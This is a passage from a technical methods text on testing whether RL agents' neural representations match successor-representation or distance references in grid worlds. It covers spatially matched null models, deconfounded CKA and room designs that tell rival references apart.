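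Training more agents does not remove this bias when the score is CKA or RSA. Chance differences between agents average out over many runs, but every agent receives the same smooth observations and is compared with the same reference. High scores in ten training runs therefore show that the result is reproducible, but they are not evidence that the agents learned transitions.

### Walls and edges

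The random maps in Guillot and Rousset's simulations have no walls, and the correlation between two positions depends only on their distance. Clifford and colleagues' estimate of the effective sample size relies on this, because it averages over all pairs of positions the same distance apart. In a room with an inner wall, two positions on opposite sides may be one cell apart in a straight line but ten steps apart for the agent, and the activity at each may be quite different. Averaging such pairs with ordinary neighbours then gives the wrong effective sample size.

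Dutilleul's formula works for any covariance matrices, but the researcher has to know them. A single map on 25 positions has 25 values, far too few to estimate 300 covariances. Repeated training runs and agents with several hundred units provide more data, though units in the same network are rarely independent.

Even a correct effective sample size only fixes the test for the correlation between two single maps. Guillot and Rousset say that researchers could adapt the method to several variables per site, but that handling distance matrices not derived from values at individual sites needs further work. For an RSA or CKA score, knowing that 100 positions carry only as much information as ten independent ones does not by itself give a significance threshold.

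## Null distributions that preserve spatial smoothness

Researchers can avoid the false positives that plain shuffling produces by using a spatially matched null, a set of scores from surrogate maps. These maps are as smooth as the agent's own, but their high and low regions are in different places. The SR is fixed, so only the agent's activity needs to be randomised.

Ecologists and neuroscientists developed the main methods for generating null distributions that preserve smoothness, and designed them for irregular field sites and folded brain surfaces. All of these methods also work on a grid, where their effects at edges and walls are easier to see.

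### Measuring smoothness

Moran's I summarises a map's smoothness in one number. If z_i is the map's value at position i after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then

I = Σ w_ij z_i z_j / Σ w_ij,

where w_ij is 1 for adjacent positions and 0 for all others. Moran's I is positive if neighbours have similar values and close to zero if the map has no smoothness. For values that rise steadily along a corridor of five cells (1, 2, 3, 4, 5), it is 0.5.

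The variogram gives more detail because it has one value for each distance h:

g(h) = half the average squared difference between values at positions h apart.

For the same corridor, g(1) = 0.5, g(2) = 2, g(3) = 4.5 and g(4) = 8. Shuffling the five values gives an average of 2.5 at every distance. The variogram of a smooth map therefore rises with distance, and shuffling the map flattens it.

### Shifting the map

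The simplest method shifts all units' maps together by a random number of rows and columns, so the correlations between units stay the same. Values shifted past one edge of the room wrap around to the opposite edge.

Brain researchers use a version of this called the spin test. They project a map of the cortex onto a sphere, rotate the sphere by a random angle and project the map back. Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025), in *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, tested it on unrelated simulated maps. When they generated the maps directly on a sphere, the average false positive rate was 5% at every level of smoothness. When they generated them on the folded cortex, the rate rose with smoothness, because projecting the cortex onto a sphere stretches some distances and shrinks others. A map's false positive rate had a correlation of 0.76 with how much its Moran's I changed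 after rotation.

Shifts preserve all distances on a ring and on a grid whose opposite edges join, so both are like the sphere in this comparison. In an ordinary room, however, a shift puts values from opposite edges side by side. For example, shifting the corridor's values by two cells gives 4, 5, 1, 2, 3, and Moran's I falls from 0.5 to 0. An inner wall causes a similar problem, because the shift moves any sharp change in activity at the wall into open space.

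Blocked cells also need a rule. They are equivalent to the medial wall in brain maps, a part of the surface with no cortex. *Spatial null models* describes several ways to handle the medial wall. Some versions of the spin test fill the gap with the nearest region's value, which can duplicate some values and lose others. Other versions drop the affected regions, so each surrogate covers a slightly different area.

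Bazinet and colleagues also tried discarding the rotations that distorted distances most. Removing about 77.5% of the rotations lowered the false positive rate to 5%, but they caution that this threshold may not work elsewhere. The remaining rotations can also resemble the original map so closely that the test misses real relationships.

Small grids allow few shifts, which limits how small p can be. A 5-by-5 grid with opposite edges joined has only 25 shifts, including the one that leaves the grid unchanged, so p cannot be below 0.04. Rotating and reflecting a square room avoids the seam where opposite edges meet, but gives only eight arrangements, so p cannot be below 0.125.

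### Shuffling, smoothing and rescaling

Viladomat, Mazumder and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Significance of Global and Local Correlations under Spatial Autocorrelation*, proposed a method that first destroys a map's smoothness and then puts it back. Burt, Helmer and colleagues (2020), in *Generative modeling of brain maps with spatial autocorrelation*, adapted it to brain maps and released it as software called BrainSMASH. For one map, it works as follows:

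1. Shuffle the values over all positions.
2. Replace each value with a weighted average of the values at its k nearest positions, with smaller weights for more distant ones.
3. Compute the variogram of the smoothed map, g_s, and find the numbers α and β that bring β·g_s + α as close as possible to the original variogram.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for several values of k and keep the one with the best fit.
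5. Multiply the smoothed map by √|β| and add independent random noise with variance |α|.

The last step works because multiplying a map by √β multiplies its variogram by β, and adding independent noise with variance α raises the variogram by α at every distance.

This method creates no artificial discontinuity at the edges, where positions have neighbours on fewer sides. To account for walls, researchers can use walking distance instead of straight-line distance, much as Burt and colleagues measure distance along the cortical surface. However, the method assumes that the map is equally smooth everywhere and that its values are normally distributed.

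The variogram fit also needs enough different distances. Burt and colleagues use only the shortest quarter of all distances. On the 5-by-5 grid, these are the distances between neighbours, diagonal neighbours and cells two steps apart in the same row or column, so the fit estimates two parameters from at most three distinct distances. A fit on such a small grid is little evidence that the surrogates have the right smoothness across the room.

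One of Burt and colleagues' examples is similar to comparing an agent with a path-distance kernel. They correlated the main pattern of gene expression across 180 regions of the cortex with each region's distance from the primary visual area. The correlation was −0.43, and its p-value was about 2 in a billion with an ordinary test but 0.25 with spatially matched surrogates. A difference between sensory and association networks in another brain map remained significant in the surrogate test (p = 0.01).

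### Flipping the signs of spatial modes

Moran spectral randomization preserves the strength of each spatial mode instead of a curve fitted to the variogram. Wagner and Dray (2015), in *Generating spatially constrained null models for irregularly spaced data*, developed it from earlier methods that randomise waves on regular grids. The researcher first chooses a matrix of weights that says which positions are neighbours. After centring, its eigenvectors v_1, v_2, … are the modes. Any map with mean zero is then a sum

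x = c_1v_1 + c_2v_2 + … + c_(n−1)v_(n−1).

In the simplest version, each surrogate keeps the size of every coefficient c_k but gives it a random sign. This preserves c_k², the map's power in each mode. It also preserves Moran's I exactly, because Moran's I is an average of one fixed value per mode, weighted by each mode's share of the power. Another version rotates pairs of modes into each other. Dray and Wagner explain in *msr*, the manual page for their software, that this preserves the total power of each pair but does not strictly preserve Moran's I.

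The modes are defined on the room itself, so there is no seam at the edges. To represent a wall, the researcher sets the weights between positions on opposite sides of it to zero. If the weights also count a bump into a wall as a step from a cell to itself, as our random walker's transition matrix does, the modes are exactly those of the SR.

With 25 positions there are 2^24 (about 17 million) sign combinations, but most may give nearly the same map. The ramp in the five-cell corridor consists almost entirely of the slowest mode, so every surrogate is nearly the same ramp or its reverse, with an absolute correlation of at least 0.98 with the original. Koussis and colleagues make the same criticism of sign flips in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation through random rotation*.

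Linear trends can also cause false positives. A population genetics guide from NESCent (2016), a US research centre, warns that the method's p-values may be too low if both variables have one. This matters in a grid world, where the coordinates are linear trends and the slowest modes of the SR resemble them.

### Rotating modes of the same wavelength

Koussis and colleagues' own method, eigenstrapping, produces more varied surrogates by rotating groups of modes with similar wavelengths. It computes the modes from the shape of the surface and finds the map's coefficient for each one. It then applies a different random rotation to each group and sums the rotated modes, weighted by the original coefficients. If the calculation uses only the modes with longer wavelengths, researchers can shuffle the part of the map those modes don't capture and add it back.

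On an open square grid, the horizontal and vertical versions of a wave have the same wavelength. Randomly rotating the two modes with the longest wavelength into each other turns a left-to-right slope into an equally steep slope in a random direction. The 24 modes of the 5-by-5 grid form eight such pairs, one group of four, and four single modes. The single modes can only change sign.

Koussis and colleagues require the modes to level off at the edge of the cortex. If an agent stays in place when a wall blocks its move, its modes also level off at the wall, so this method also works in a room with edges. A rectangular room, or one with an inner wall, usually has few modes with exactly equal wavelengths, so researchers have to decide which modes have wavelengths close enough to group.

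Adding many independently rotated modes tends to produce normally distributed values, whatever the distribution in the original map. This is a problem for networks whose units are inactive at most positions and never have negative activity. Koussis and colleagues offer an optional correction that restores the original distribution of values. This correction could change the smoothness on a small grid, so the smoothness is worth checking afterwards.

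### False positives with smooth surrogates

Preserving smoothness lowers the false positive rate, but not always to 5%. According to Koussis and colleagues, Markello and Misic found rates 2 to 10 times higher than expected for the spin test and BrainSMASH on very smooth brain maps. Koussis and colleagues add that sign flips performed worse than eigenstrapping in similar tests. In *Recommendations for spatial nulls*, Markello and Misic favour a version of the spin test that rotates a fine-grained map and then averages it within regions, although most other versions had very similar error rates.

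Koussis and colleagues compared three methods on 1,000 pairs of unrelated simulated maps at each of seven levels of smoothness. These are the false positive rates for two of the smoother levels:

| Method | Smooth maps (level 2) | Very smooth maps (level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenmode rotation | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Spin test | 7.4% | 12.3% |
| BrainSMASH | 29.2% | 36.3% |

The result for eigenmode rotation is encouraging, but the method's developers ran the comparison themselves and matched the number of modes to the average smoothness of the simulated maps. For the smoothest maps, they used only three to eight modes. A researcher who has to choose this number for a single agent might see a smaller advantage.

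BrainSMASH probably did badly because its surrogates were not smooth enough over long distances. This is a serious weakness for comparisons with the SR, whose broadest modes have the most weight. *A General Method for Resampling Autocorrelated Spatial Data* (Arthur, 2024) argues that no existing approach is ideal, because each requires either difficult calculations or detailed knowledge of how the data arose, and proposes another resampling method.

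A method with the right false positive rate may still miss real relationships. When Koussis and colleagues simulated truly correlated maps, eigenmode rotation detected nearly all the relationships in rough maps but fewer in very smooth ones, where chance correlations are often as strong as the real ones.

#### Uneven smoothness

An agent's activity may change quickly near a goal and slowly in the rest of the room. Koussis and colleagues simulated this kind of uneven smoothness with maps that were rough in one half and smooth in the other. The false positive rate of eigenmode rotation stayed near 5% when the halves differed by up to 0.7 on their smoothness scale, and rose above 5% for larger differences.

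If a map's smoothness is uneven, a shift moves a rough patch intact, while matching the variogram spreads an average amount of roughness over the whole map. Neither gives a suitable null if the roughness is tied to a particular place, such as a doorway. Computing Moran's I separately for different parts of the room helps, because a single value for the whole map can hide the unevenness.

#### The corrected Mantel test

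The results so far are for single maps. Crabot and colleagues extended Moran spectral randomization to distance matrices, which makes it relevant to RSA. They randomise the underlying maps, then recompute the distances and the Mantel statistic. If only the distances are available, they find coordinates that reproduce them and randomise those coordinates.

In the simulations where the ordinary Mantel test did badly, the corrected test had a false positive rate of about 5% as long as the weights were correct. It also detected real relationships about as often as the ordinary test did. The false positive rate rose to 11.5% when the data came from one network of neighbouring sites and the surrogates were built with another. Choosing among five candidate networks by how well their modes explained the data brought it back to 4.9%.

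They also subtract the average surrogate score from the observed score. This removes the part of the score that smoothness alone would produce on average, but not the random variation around it. To compare studies, they suggest dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the surrogate scores.

### Correlations between units

An agent representation usually has hundreds of correlated units. Shifts, sign flips and rotations preserve these correlations if every unit gets the same random change. By default, however, BrainSpace, a toolbox for brain maps, gives each map its own random signs, so researchers have to switch on joint randomisation.

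Shuffling and smoothing each unit separately can greatly change the number of dimensions in a representation. If all 512 units have the same slope across the 5-by-5 room, the agent's representation has one dimension and a CKA of 0.59 with the SR at γ = 0.8. Each surrogate has 512 different smooth maps, whose average similarity falls off evenly in all directions, so it scores higher than the agent. The agent's score then looks unusually low only because the surrogates have more dimensions.

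One remedy is to apply the method to the agent's principal components instead of its units and then recombine them. This keeps the number of components the same. However, the new components can be correlated by chance, which changes the participation ratio. Researchers should therefore compare the surrogates' participation ratio with the original's.

### When surrogates cannot change the score

Some of these methods have no power at all when the reference is the SR of an open grid. The following calculation is our own. Let x_u be the map of unit u with its mean removed, and let L be the centred Gram matrix of the reference. Then

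CKA = Σ_u x_uᵀLx_u / [‖L‖ · √(Σ_u Σ_v (x_u · x_v)²)].

The numerator adds up how well each unit's map fits the reference. Apart from ‖L‖, the denominator depends only on the units and their correlations with each other.

Shifts with joined edges, sign flips and rotations of modes all multiply a map by an orthogonal matrix R. If every unit gets the same R, the products x_u · x_v do not change, and neither does the bottom of the fraction. On the top, x_uᵀLx_u becomes x_uᵀ(RᵀLR)x_u. The score therefore stays the same whenever

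RᵀLR = L.

This condition holds for every shift on a ring or a grid with joined edges if the agent moves by the same rule everywhere, even if it prefers one direction. The RSA score does not change either, because every shifted pair of positions has the same reference distance as the original pair. An agent that has learned the SR perfectly scores 1.00 before and after every shift, so p = 1.

Sign flips also satisfy the condition if they use the reference's own modes. With L = Σ b_k v_kv_kᵀ, each mode appears twice in its term, so changing its sign has no effect. Rotations satisfy the condition if they mix only modes with equal weight b_k. In an open square room with a randomly moving agent, both methods therefore leave CKA unchanged whatever the agent has learned. Ordinary RSA can still change somewhat under flips and rotations because it does not centre the distances the way CKA does.

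For the coordinate code on the 5-by-5 grid at γ = 0.8, every surrogate made by joint sign flips or rotations has the same CKA with the SR as the original code, 0.83, so the test gives p = 1. This is correct for a code without predictions, but the test would also give p = 1 for an agent that had learned the SR.

Randomising each unit separately makes the scores vary again, but only by changing the correlations between units, which have nothing to do with the reference. The numerator still cannot change, because each unit's contribution to it stays the same. If we rotate the two units of the coordinate code separately, each becomes a slope in its own random direction. The surrogates score between 0.59 and 0.83, with an average of about 0.69. The original slopes are at right angles, which gives the highest possible score, so 999 surrogates would give p = 0.001. The test would therefore indicate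 a match with the SR for an agent that represents only its coordinates.

Crabot and colleagues' corrected test did have power because they compared maps whose high and low regions were in particular places, and randomising one map moved those regions. The open-grid SR, when used as the reference, has no such arrangement. Open-grid SRs differ from one another only in how much weight each mode has, and the surrogates are designed to preserve the agent's mode weights.

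An entrywise correlation avoids the problem with shifts if the network has one output per position. Shifting the agent's map moves the rows of its learned matrix but leaves the columns in place, so predictions no longer line up with the positions they are about. On a ring of 64 positions, a network that reproduces M exactly matches it at only one of the 64 shifts, so a test over all shifts gives p = 1/64 ≈ 0.016.

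### The choice of adjacency

Whether surrogates can test for the effect of a wall depends on whether they include it. Suppose a wall between positions 64 and 1 turns the same ring into a track. The agent moves left or right at random, stays in place at the wall, and γ = 0.9. Surrogates can come from shifts around the open ring, which ignore the wall, or from joint sign flips in the modes of the track, which include it. For CKA with the SR's rows as features, the two tests give these p-values:

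| Agent's activity | Shifts around the open ring | Flips in the track's modes |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the SR's rows | 0.016 | 1 |
| One unit that rises steadily from end to end | 0.016 | 1 |
| Cosine and sine around the ring | 1 | 1 |

The first test can detect the wall in an agent's activity. If the activity has a break between positions 64 and 1, every shift moves the break to the wrong place and lowers the score. The cosine-and-sine agent's activity has no break, and its score is the same at every shift. No agent can pass the second test, because every surrogate has the wall built in.

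A significant result does not show that the agent predicts future visits, because a unit whose activity simply rises from one end of the track to the other passes the first test as easily as the SR does. Choosing an environment in which the SR and walking distance differ is a separate problem.

A null built on the walled grid is still useful if the claim is about something other than walls. For example, the SR of an agent that heads for a goal depends on its policy as well as on the room. The modes of a random walk in that room will generally not be the modes of this SR, so sign flips can change the score. A significant result would then suggest structure beyond the layout of the walls. The surrogates should contain everything the rival explanation accounts for but not the structure the researcher wants to detect.

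Grouping modes of different wavelengths can make a test with no power appear to work. On an eight-position track at γ = 0.9, a single unit that follows the slowest mode has a CKA of 0.98 with the SR, while one that follows the second-slowest mode scores 0.21. If a researcher groups these two modes and rotates between them, nearly every surrogate of the first unit scores lower than the original, and the test gives a significant result only because the surrogates are less smooth. The problem is smaller on a cortical surface, which has thousands of closely spaced modes, than on a small grid, where neighbouring modes can have very different weights.

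### A procedure for testing a similarity score

1. State the hypothesis together with the explanation it has to beat. "The agent learned the SR" is too vague for a test. "The agent's activity reflects the dividing wall, which smoothness over an open room would not explain" is specific enough.

2. Choose surrogates that fit the rival explanation. In this example, they should have the smoothness of an open room and ignore the wall. Apply the same random change to all units, or check that another method keeps the participation ratio about the same.

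3. Before testing the agent, run the test on the reference itself, as if it were an agent that had learned the matrix perfectly. If this does not give a small p-value, the test cannot detect even a perfect match. Also run it on simulated agents that have the right smoothness but no other relation to the reference. No more than about 5% of them should pass.

4. Compare the surrogates with the agent's original maps. Moran's I and the variogram should agree, including near edges and walls. If the surrogates are rougher, the p-value will probably be too low. If they are nearly copies of the original or its reverse, the test may have little power.

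5. Repeat every fitting choice for each surrogate, as in a shuffle test on the best of several scores. This applies to the layer, the discount factor and the kernel width.

6. Use enough surrogates, since their number limits how small the p-value can be, and make sure they belong to the right map. neuromaps' *Spatial nulls for significance testing*, a guide to software for comparing brain maps, warns that the software cannot check this, so it is easy to randomise one map and test another by mistake.

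7. Report the observed score, the average surrogate score and the p-value, as well as the method and the adjacency used to build the surrogates. For example, a CKA of 0.91 with a surrogate average of 0.88 and p = 0.21 would mean that smoothness could explain most of the score. The same CKA with an average of 0.60 and p = 0.002 would be good evidence for whatever structure the surrogates left out.

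## Removing position from the score and separating rival reference matrices

A researcher can use surrogate maps to see how high a smooth but otherwise arbitrary agent would score. Two other methods also deal with smoothness. The first subtracts from both matrices whatever position alone can explain and scores what is left. The second leaves the score unchanged and compares the agent with several reference matrices, including some that contain only distance.

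### Deconfounded CKA

Image classifiers have a similar problem, because similar pictures produce similar activity in almost any network. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, treat the similarity of the inputs as a confounder and remove it by regression. Their deconfounded CKA has four steps:

1. Compute the Gram matrix of the inputs, K⁰, with the same kernel as for the two representations.
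2. For each representation's Gram matrix K, find the multiple of K⁰ that comes closest to it. The least-squares answer is α = Σ K⁰(i, j)K(i, j) / Σ K⁰(i, j)².
3. Keep the residual K − αK⁰. It can have negative eigenvalues, which a valid kernel cannot, so set those to zero and rescale the rest.
4. Compute CKA between the two residual matrices.

The RSA version uses squared Euclidean distances and takes the Spearman correlation between the residuals, so it doesn't need the eigenvalue step.

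Cui and colleagues illustrated the problem with 20 small photographs and the first layer of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They made two random networks by adding different noise to every parameter of a pretrained one. Ordinary CKA between these two was 0.99. The pretrained network and a copy fine-tuned on similar photographs should share many low-level features, but their CKA was only 0.95. After the adjustment, the random pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72.

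That is only one pair of each kind, but a larger test gave a similar result. Cui and colleagues compared 50 newly trained networks with the pretrained one and counted how many scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks did. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, deconfounded CKA identified all 50, while ordinary CKA identified none or 28%, depending on how they had randomised the networks. From the fifth block on, deconfounded CKA identified almost none either, possibly because the input's influence is no longer simply additive after so many nonlinear layers.

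### Adjusting for position on a grid

In a grid world, K⁰ can be computed from straight-line distance or from the agent's observations. Adjusting for observations tests whether the agent's activity has structure that was not already in its input. If every position has an unrelated code, the observations carry no information about distance, so any smoothness the agent develops stays in the score. Adjusting for straight-line distance removes smoothness whether it came from the input or the agent developed it. If the agent has memory, adjusting for the observation at each position is not enough, because the agent's activity also mixes in observations from recent steps.

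Researchers can also adjust for several variables at once. *Distributed cognitive maps reflecting real distances between places and views* used multiple regression to relate distances between human brain patterns to physical distance, visual dissimilarity and differences in visible landmarks.

The eight-position ring at γ = 0.9 shows what the regression does. Suppose the observation at position j is the pair of coordinates cos(2πj/8) and sin(2πj/8). Its Gram matrix contains only the slowest pair of modes, so the regression removes exactly that pair from the agent and from the SR. These are the linear CKA scores with the SR's rows before and after:

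| Agent's code | Ordinary CKA | After removing the coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine and sine | 0.99 | undefined, nothing remains |
| Bumps, σ = 1 | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| One-hot | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| The SR's own rows | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The adjustment works perfectly on the cosine-and-sine agent, which only copied its input. But the bumps still score 0.94, although they contain no predictions either. The one-hot code's score rises, because removing the SR's slowest modes makes its remaining weights much more equal. Residual scores are therefore on a different scale from ordinary ones, and a value such as 0.88 means little without its own null distribution.

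### Why a residual score still needs a matched null

Ecologists have tried almost the same correction in the partial Mantel test, which regresses two distance matrices on geographic distance and correlates the residuals. In the simulations with smooth maps, its false positive rate was nearly as high as that of the simple Mantel test.

Guillot and Rousset explain that a smooth random map varies in a far more complex way than a linear trend. Regression on distance removes little of this variation, so the residuals remain almost as spatially structured as the original values. Shuffling the positions then destroys the structure in the residuals, as it does in the raw maps. The partial test did work when the only spatial structure was a linear trend. Four ways of permuting the data gave the same results, so the details of the shuffle do not explain the failure.

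In a network with hundreds of units, the average fall-off in similarity with distance is most of what remains, and a regression can remove it only if the fitted curve has the right shape. On the same ring, the cosine-and-sine agent has a Pearson RSA score of 0.999 with the SR. After regressing both sets of distances on the number of steps between positions, the residuals still have a correlation of 0.995. Both sets rise steeply at first and then level off, so subtracting a straight line from each leaves the same bend in both.

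A more flexible regression removes too much. If it fits a separate value for each number of steps, it removes everything from both the agent and the SR. If it uses the straight-line distance across the circle, it removes everything from the agent, because the agent's distances are exactly proportional to the straight-line distances.

A residual score therefore needs a spatially matched null, and the researcher has to repeat the regression for every surrogate. Gröger and colleagues likewise treat confounding by the inputs as separate from the raw-score bias that their calibration corrects. The adjustment also doesn't give power to a surrogate method that has none. On the open ring, shifted surrogates still give p = 1 for a perfect SR if K⁰ depends only on the number of steps.

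### Over-adjustment

In Cui and colleagues' image experiments, the similarity of the pictures is a nuisance. Distance on a grid is different because the room's layout determines which moves are possible, and those moves determine the SR. Regressing out distance therefore removes part of the structure the researcher hopes to find.

The partial correlation shows how much. Let r_AR be the correlation between the agent's distances and the reference's, and let r_AE and r_RE be their correlations with straight-line distance. The correlation that remains after regressing both on straight-line distance is

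r_AR·E = (r_AR − r_AE · r_RE) / √[(1 − r_AE²)(1 − r_RE²)].

In an open room with two rows of five cells, a randomly moving agent and γ = 0.8, straight-line distance has a correlation of 0.98 with the distances between the SR's rows over the 45 pairs of positions. It therefore accounts for 96% of their variance. An agent that reproduces the SR exactly still has a partial correlation of 1, but that correlation depends entirely on the remaining 4%. If unrelated noise adds 10% to the variance of the agent's distances, the ordinary correlation falls only to 0.95, while the partial correlation falls to 0.54.

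For an agent that represents walking distance, the adjustment reduces the correlation with the SR in this room from 0.94 to 0.08.

A low residual score in an open room is therefore weak evidence against the SR. A high score is more informative if it beats a matched null, but it rules out only the explanation included in the regression. Adjusting for observations is usually better than adjusting for distance, because the agent's input is a real alternative source of smoothness and the researcher can choose that input. To control for distance, I would rather change the room than adjust the score.

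### Comparing rival references

The alternative is to give every explanation its own reference matrix. For a grid world, a reasonable set is straight-line distance, path distance, the SR of a random walk and the SR of the agent's own policy. The researcher scores the agent against each matrix and tests whether the differences between the scores are reliable.

Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues (2026), in *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, did something similar with recordings from rats and mice in square boxes. They studied the subiculum, the main output region of the hippocampus, and CA1, a part of the hippocampus with many place cells. One of their models learned an SR from the animals' real paths, which tend to follow the walls. A second learned from a simulated random walk, and a third consisted only of place cells. These are the RSA scores:

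| Recordings | SR, real paths | SR, random walk | Place cells only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subiculum, 14 animals | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| CA1, 8 animals | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

In the subiculum, the SR from real paths scored significantly higher than the random-walk SR (p = 0.018) and the place cells (p < 0.001). In CA1, neither difference was significant. The SR's score of 0.85 in CA1 is not strong support on its own, because a model without any predictions scored 0.81. The differences in the subiculum are also small, and the argument depends on their consistency across animals.

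#### Testing the difference

For trained agents, each training run takes the place of an animal. The researcher subtracts one reference's score from the other's in each run and tests whether the differences are centred on zero. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* requires at least 12 subjects for its default test across subjects, which suggests training at least 12 agents.

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* warns that a test across subjects does not justify conclusions about new experimental conditions. It addresses this with a bootstrap that resamples subjects and conditions together. I think rooms are the natural conditions to resample in a grid world. Training twelve agents in one maze can show that the path-distance reference reliably outperforms its rivals in that maze, but a claim about mazes in general requires several layouts.

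The reference matrices also need equally tuned parameters. Fang and Rajan chose the γ that gave the best overall match between their kernel and the network, which was 0.8 for the grid and 0.6 for tree-shaped mazes. If the path-distance kernel gets its best γ while the straight-line kernel keeps an arbitrary width, the path-distance kernel may score higher only because it was tuned. A fair comparison requires tuning both kernels on one set of agents and testing them on another.

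Even the best reference matrix in the set may describe the network's activity poorly. Fang and Rajan doubt their measure in tree mazes, because the kernel probably does not capture how the network's activity splits into branches there.

### Two rows of five cells with a wall

In a good test room, the reference matrices differ clearly, and the researcher can check this before training anything. In the open room with two rows of five cells, the correlation is 0.96 between straight-line distance and path distance, and 0.94 between path distance and the random-walk SR. An agent that had learned the SR perfectly would score 1.00 against the SR and 0.98 against straight-line distance, a difference that a little noise would hide.

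Now suppose a wall with a gap only at the right end divides the two rows. The room becomes a ten-cell corridor folded in half. The two left-end cells are still 1 apart in space, but the agent needs 9 steps to get between them. With γ = 0.8, a kernel based on straight-line distance gives this pair 0.8, while the path-distance kernel gives it 0.8⁹, or about 0.13. The SR entry for this pair differs even more between the two rooms, falling from 0.89 in the open room to 0.0007 with the wall, for a randomly moving agent.

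To see how well the wall separates all four references, suppose the agent's reward is in the bottom-left cell and its own policy is to walk straight there and stay. The table gives the Pearson RSA scores of four idealised agents:

| The agent represents | Straight-line distance | Path distance | SR, random walk | SR, own policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its coordinates | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
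| Its position along the corridor | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| The random-walk SR | 0.54 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| The SR of its own policy | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The wall makes straight-line distance easy to tell apart from path distance and the two SRs. Its score with the random-walk SR, 0.54, is higher than its other two because the random-walk SR mostly distinguishes near from far, and many neighbours in space are still neighbours along the corridor. As on the walled ring, path distance and the two SRs remain hard to tell apart, with scores of 0.88 to 0.93.

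The wall also makes adjustment more useful. Straight-line distance now accounts for only 29% of the variance in the SR's distances, so the same noise lowers the partial correlation only to 0.94, compared with 0.54 in the open room.

### Matched pairs

A researcher can also remove the effect of straight-line distance by choosing which pairs of positions to compare. Klein, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL*, used this method on agents that had learned to reach goals in a U-shaped maze. The part of the network that estimates the distance to a goal represents positions as points. Klein and colleagues wanted to know whether distances between these points reflected distances along the route through the maze. They note that a high correlation with route distance would not settle this, since route distance also correlates with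 straight-line distance.

They therefore selected 81,007 comparisons between two pairs of positions with nearly the same straight-line distance but route lengths that differed by at least 10 units. They counted how often the network placed the two positions with the longer route further apart. Guessing gives 50%, and ranking by straight-line distance gives roughly the same. Networks that used distances in a curved, hyperbolic space did better than those that used ordinary Euclidean distance, over ten training runs of each.

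In the room with two rows, 13 pairs of cells are 1 apart in space. Nine of these pairs are one step apart, and the wall separates the other four. Comparing each of the nine with each of the four gives 36 comparisons. An agent that represents its coordinates gets 50%, since all 13 distances are equal. The other three agents in the table get 100%. The test uses no regression, so it requires no assumption about how similarity falls off with distance. It does need a wall, because an open room has few pairs with the same straight-line distance and very different routes.

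### Walls, one-way moves and changed policies

A wall is informative only if the agent cannot see it or if the researcher accounts for what the agent sees. *Visual Place Cell Encoding* (2025) simulated place cells driven by visual features and found that their activity was more similar for two places on the same side of a wall than for places on opposite sides. Visual features can therefore produce this pattern without any information about transitions, so observation similarity belongs among the rival references unless the observations are the same with and without the wall.

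An agent may also combine two kinds of distance. *Integration of Euclidean and path distances in hippocampal maps* used roadblocks in a virtual city so that some objects were far apart in a straight line but close by road, or the reverse. It tested the two distances and their product as separate references.

One-way moves separate reference matrices that depend on direction from those that do not. Suppose the agent can step from the bottom-left cell to the top-left cell but not back. The path is then 1 step there and 9 steps back, so the path-distance kernel has entries of 0.8 and 0.13 for the same two cells. No symmetric distance can match both, which Klein and colleagues name as a limitation of their method. As on the one-way ring, RSA and CKA cannot test the direction itself, so testing it requires comparing the matrices entry by entry.

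Changing the policy is the best way to separate the SR from path distance, because it changes the SR while the room and its path distances stay the same. In the corridor, the last two cells at each end are one step apart. In the random-walk SR, the distance between the rows for these two cells is 2.30 at both ends. In the SR of the agent that walks to the reward, it is 1.41 at the rewarded end and 1.07 at the other. If the reward moves to the opposite end and the agent learns the new route, these two values swap, and the full sets of SR distances before and after the move correlate at only 0.75.

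The value of each position also changes when the reward moves, so an agent that represents only value could show a similar shift. This experiment therefore needs a separate reference matrix for value.

Some experiments give no reason to expect a difference between policies. *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation* used the SR of a random walk because participants had travelled each route equally often in both directions. A trained agent that heads for a reward seldom travels this evenly, so its random-walk SR is only one of several rival reference matrices.

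## Scores reported for trained and untrained networks

In studies of real agents, researchers usually compare a similarity score with a baseline they can measure directly, such as the raw input, the same network before training, or the average over all pairs of positions. Each baseline rules out some explanations, but none is designed to be as smooth as the trained agent's representation. These comparisons therefore don't test how much smoothness contributes to the agent's score, even when that score is far above the baseline.

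### A transformer and the path-distance kernel

Fang and Rajan trained their transformer on many versions of the same 5-by-5 grid, each with new observations and a new reward position. They created the observations by taking a matrix whose entries σ^d shrink as the straight-line distance d between two positions grows, multiplying it by a random matrix, and scaling each position's vector to unit length. Observations in different versions are therefore unrelated, but within one version nearby positions have similar observations.

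They then computed CKA between the network's activity and the path-distance kernel γ^D, which they used directly as the reference's Gram matrix. They plotted the scores for 100 test environments but did not list them. The score rose with the length of the exploratory walk and was highest in the second of three layers. A plot of the first two principal components showed no spatial order after one step of experience but resembled the grid after 250 steps.

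The baseline is the CKA of the raw observations, which shows how much of the score the input alone can produce. Comparing short and long walks is a stronger control, because the weights and observations stay the same and only the agent's experience changes. The rise in the score therefore shows that the network uses the walk to arrange the positions.

A comparison between environments supports this. After enough experience, activity at the same position in two environments was more similar than activity at different positions. Since the observations in the two environments are unrelated, their smoothness cannot explain the greater similarity at matching positions.

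This is good evidence that the network builds a smooth map of the room. It doesn't show that the map follows path distance, because path distance and straight-line distance correlate at 0.965 over the 300 pairs of positions on a 5-by-5 grid. Fang and Rajan conclude that the network aligns its activity with straight-line geometry, partly because straight-line values were easier to decode. The network also found shortcuts through positions it had often not seen, in over 60% of tests compared with 2% by chance.

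The confidence intervals in this analysis cover different environments, but all the scores come from one network, which Fang and Rajan selected from several training runs for its performance. The intervals therefore do not show how much the score would vary if they trained the network again.

#### Choosing γ by best fit

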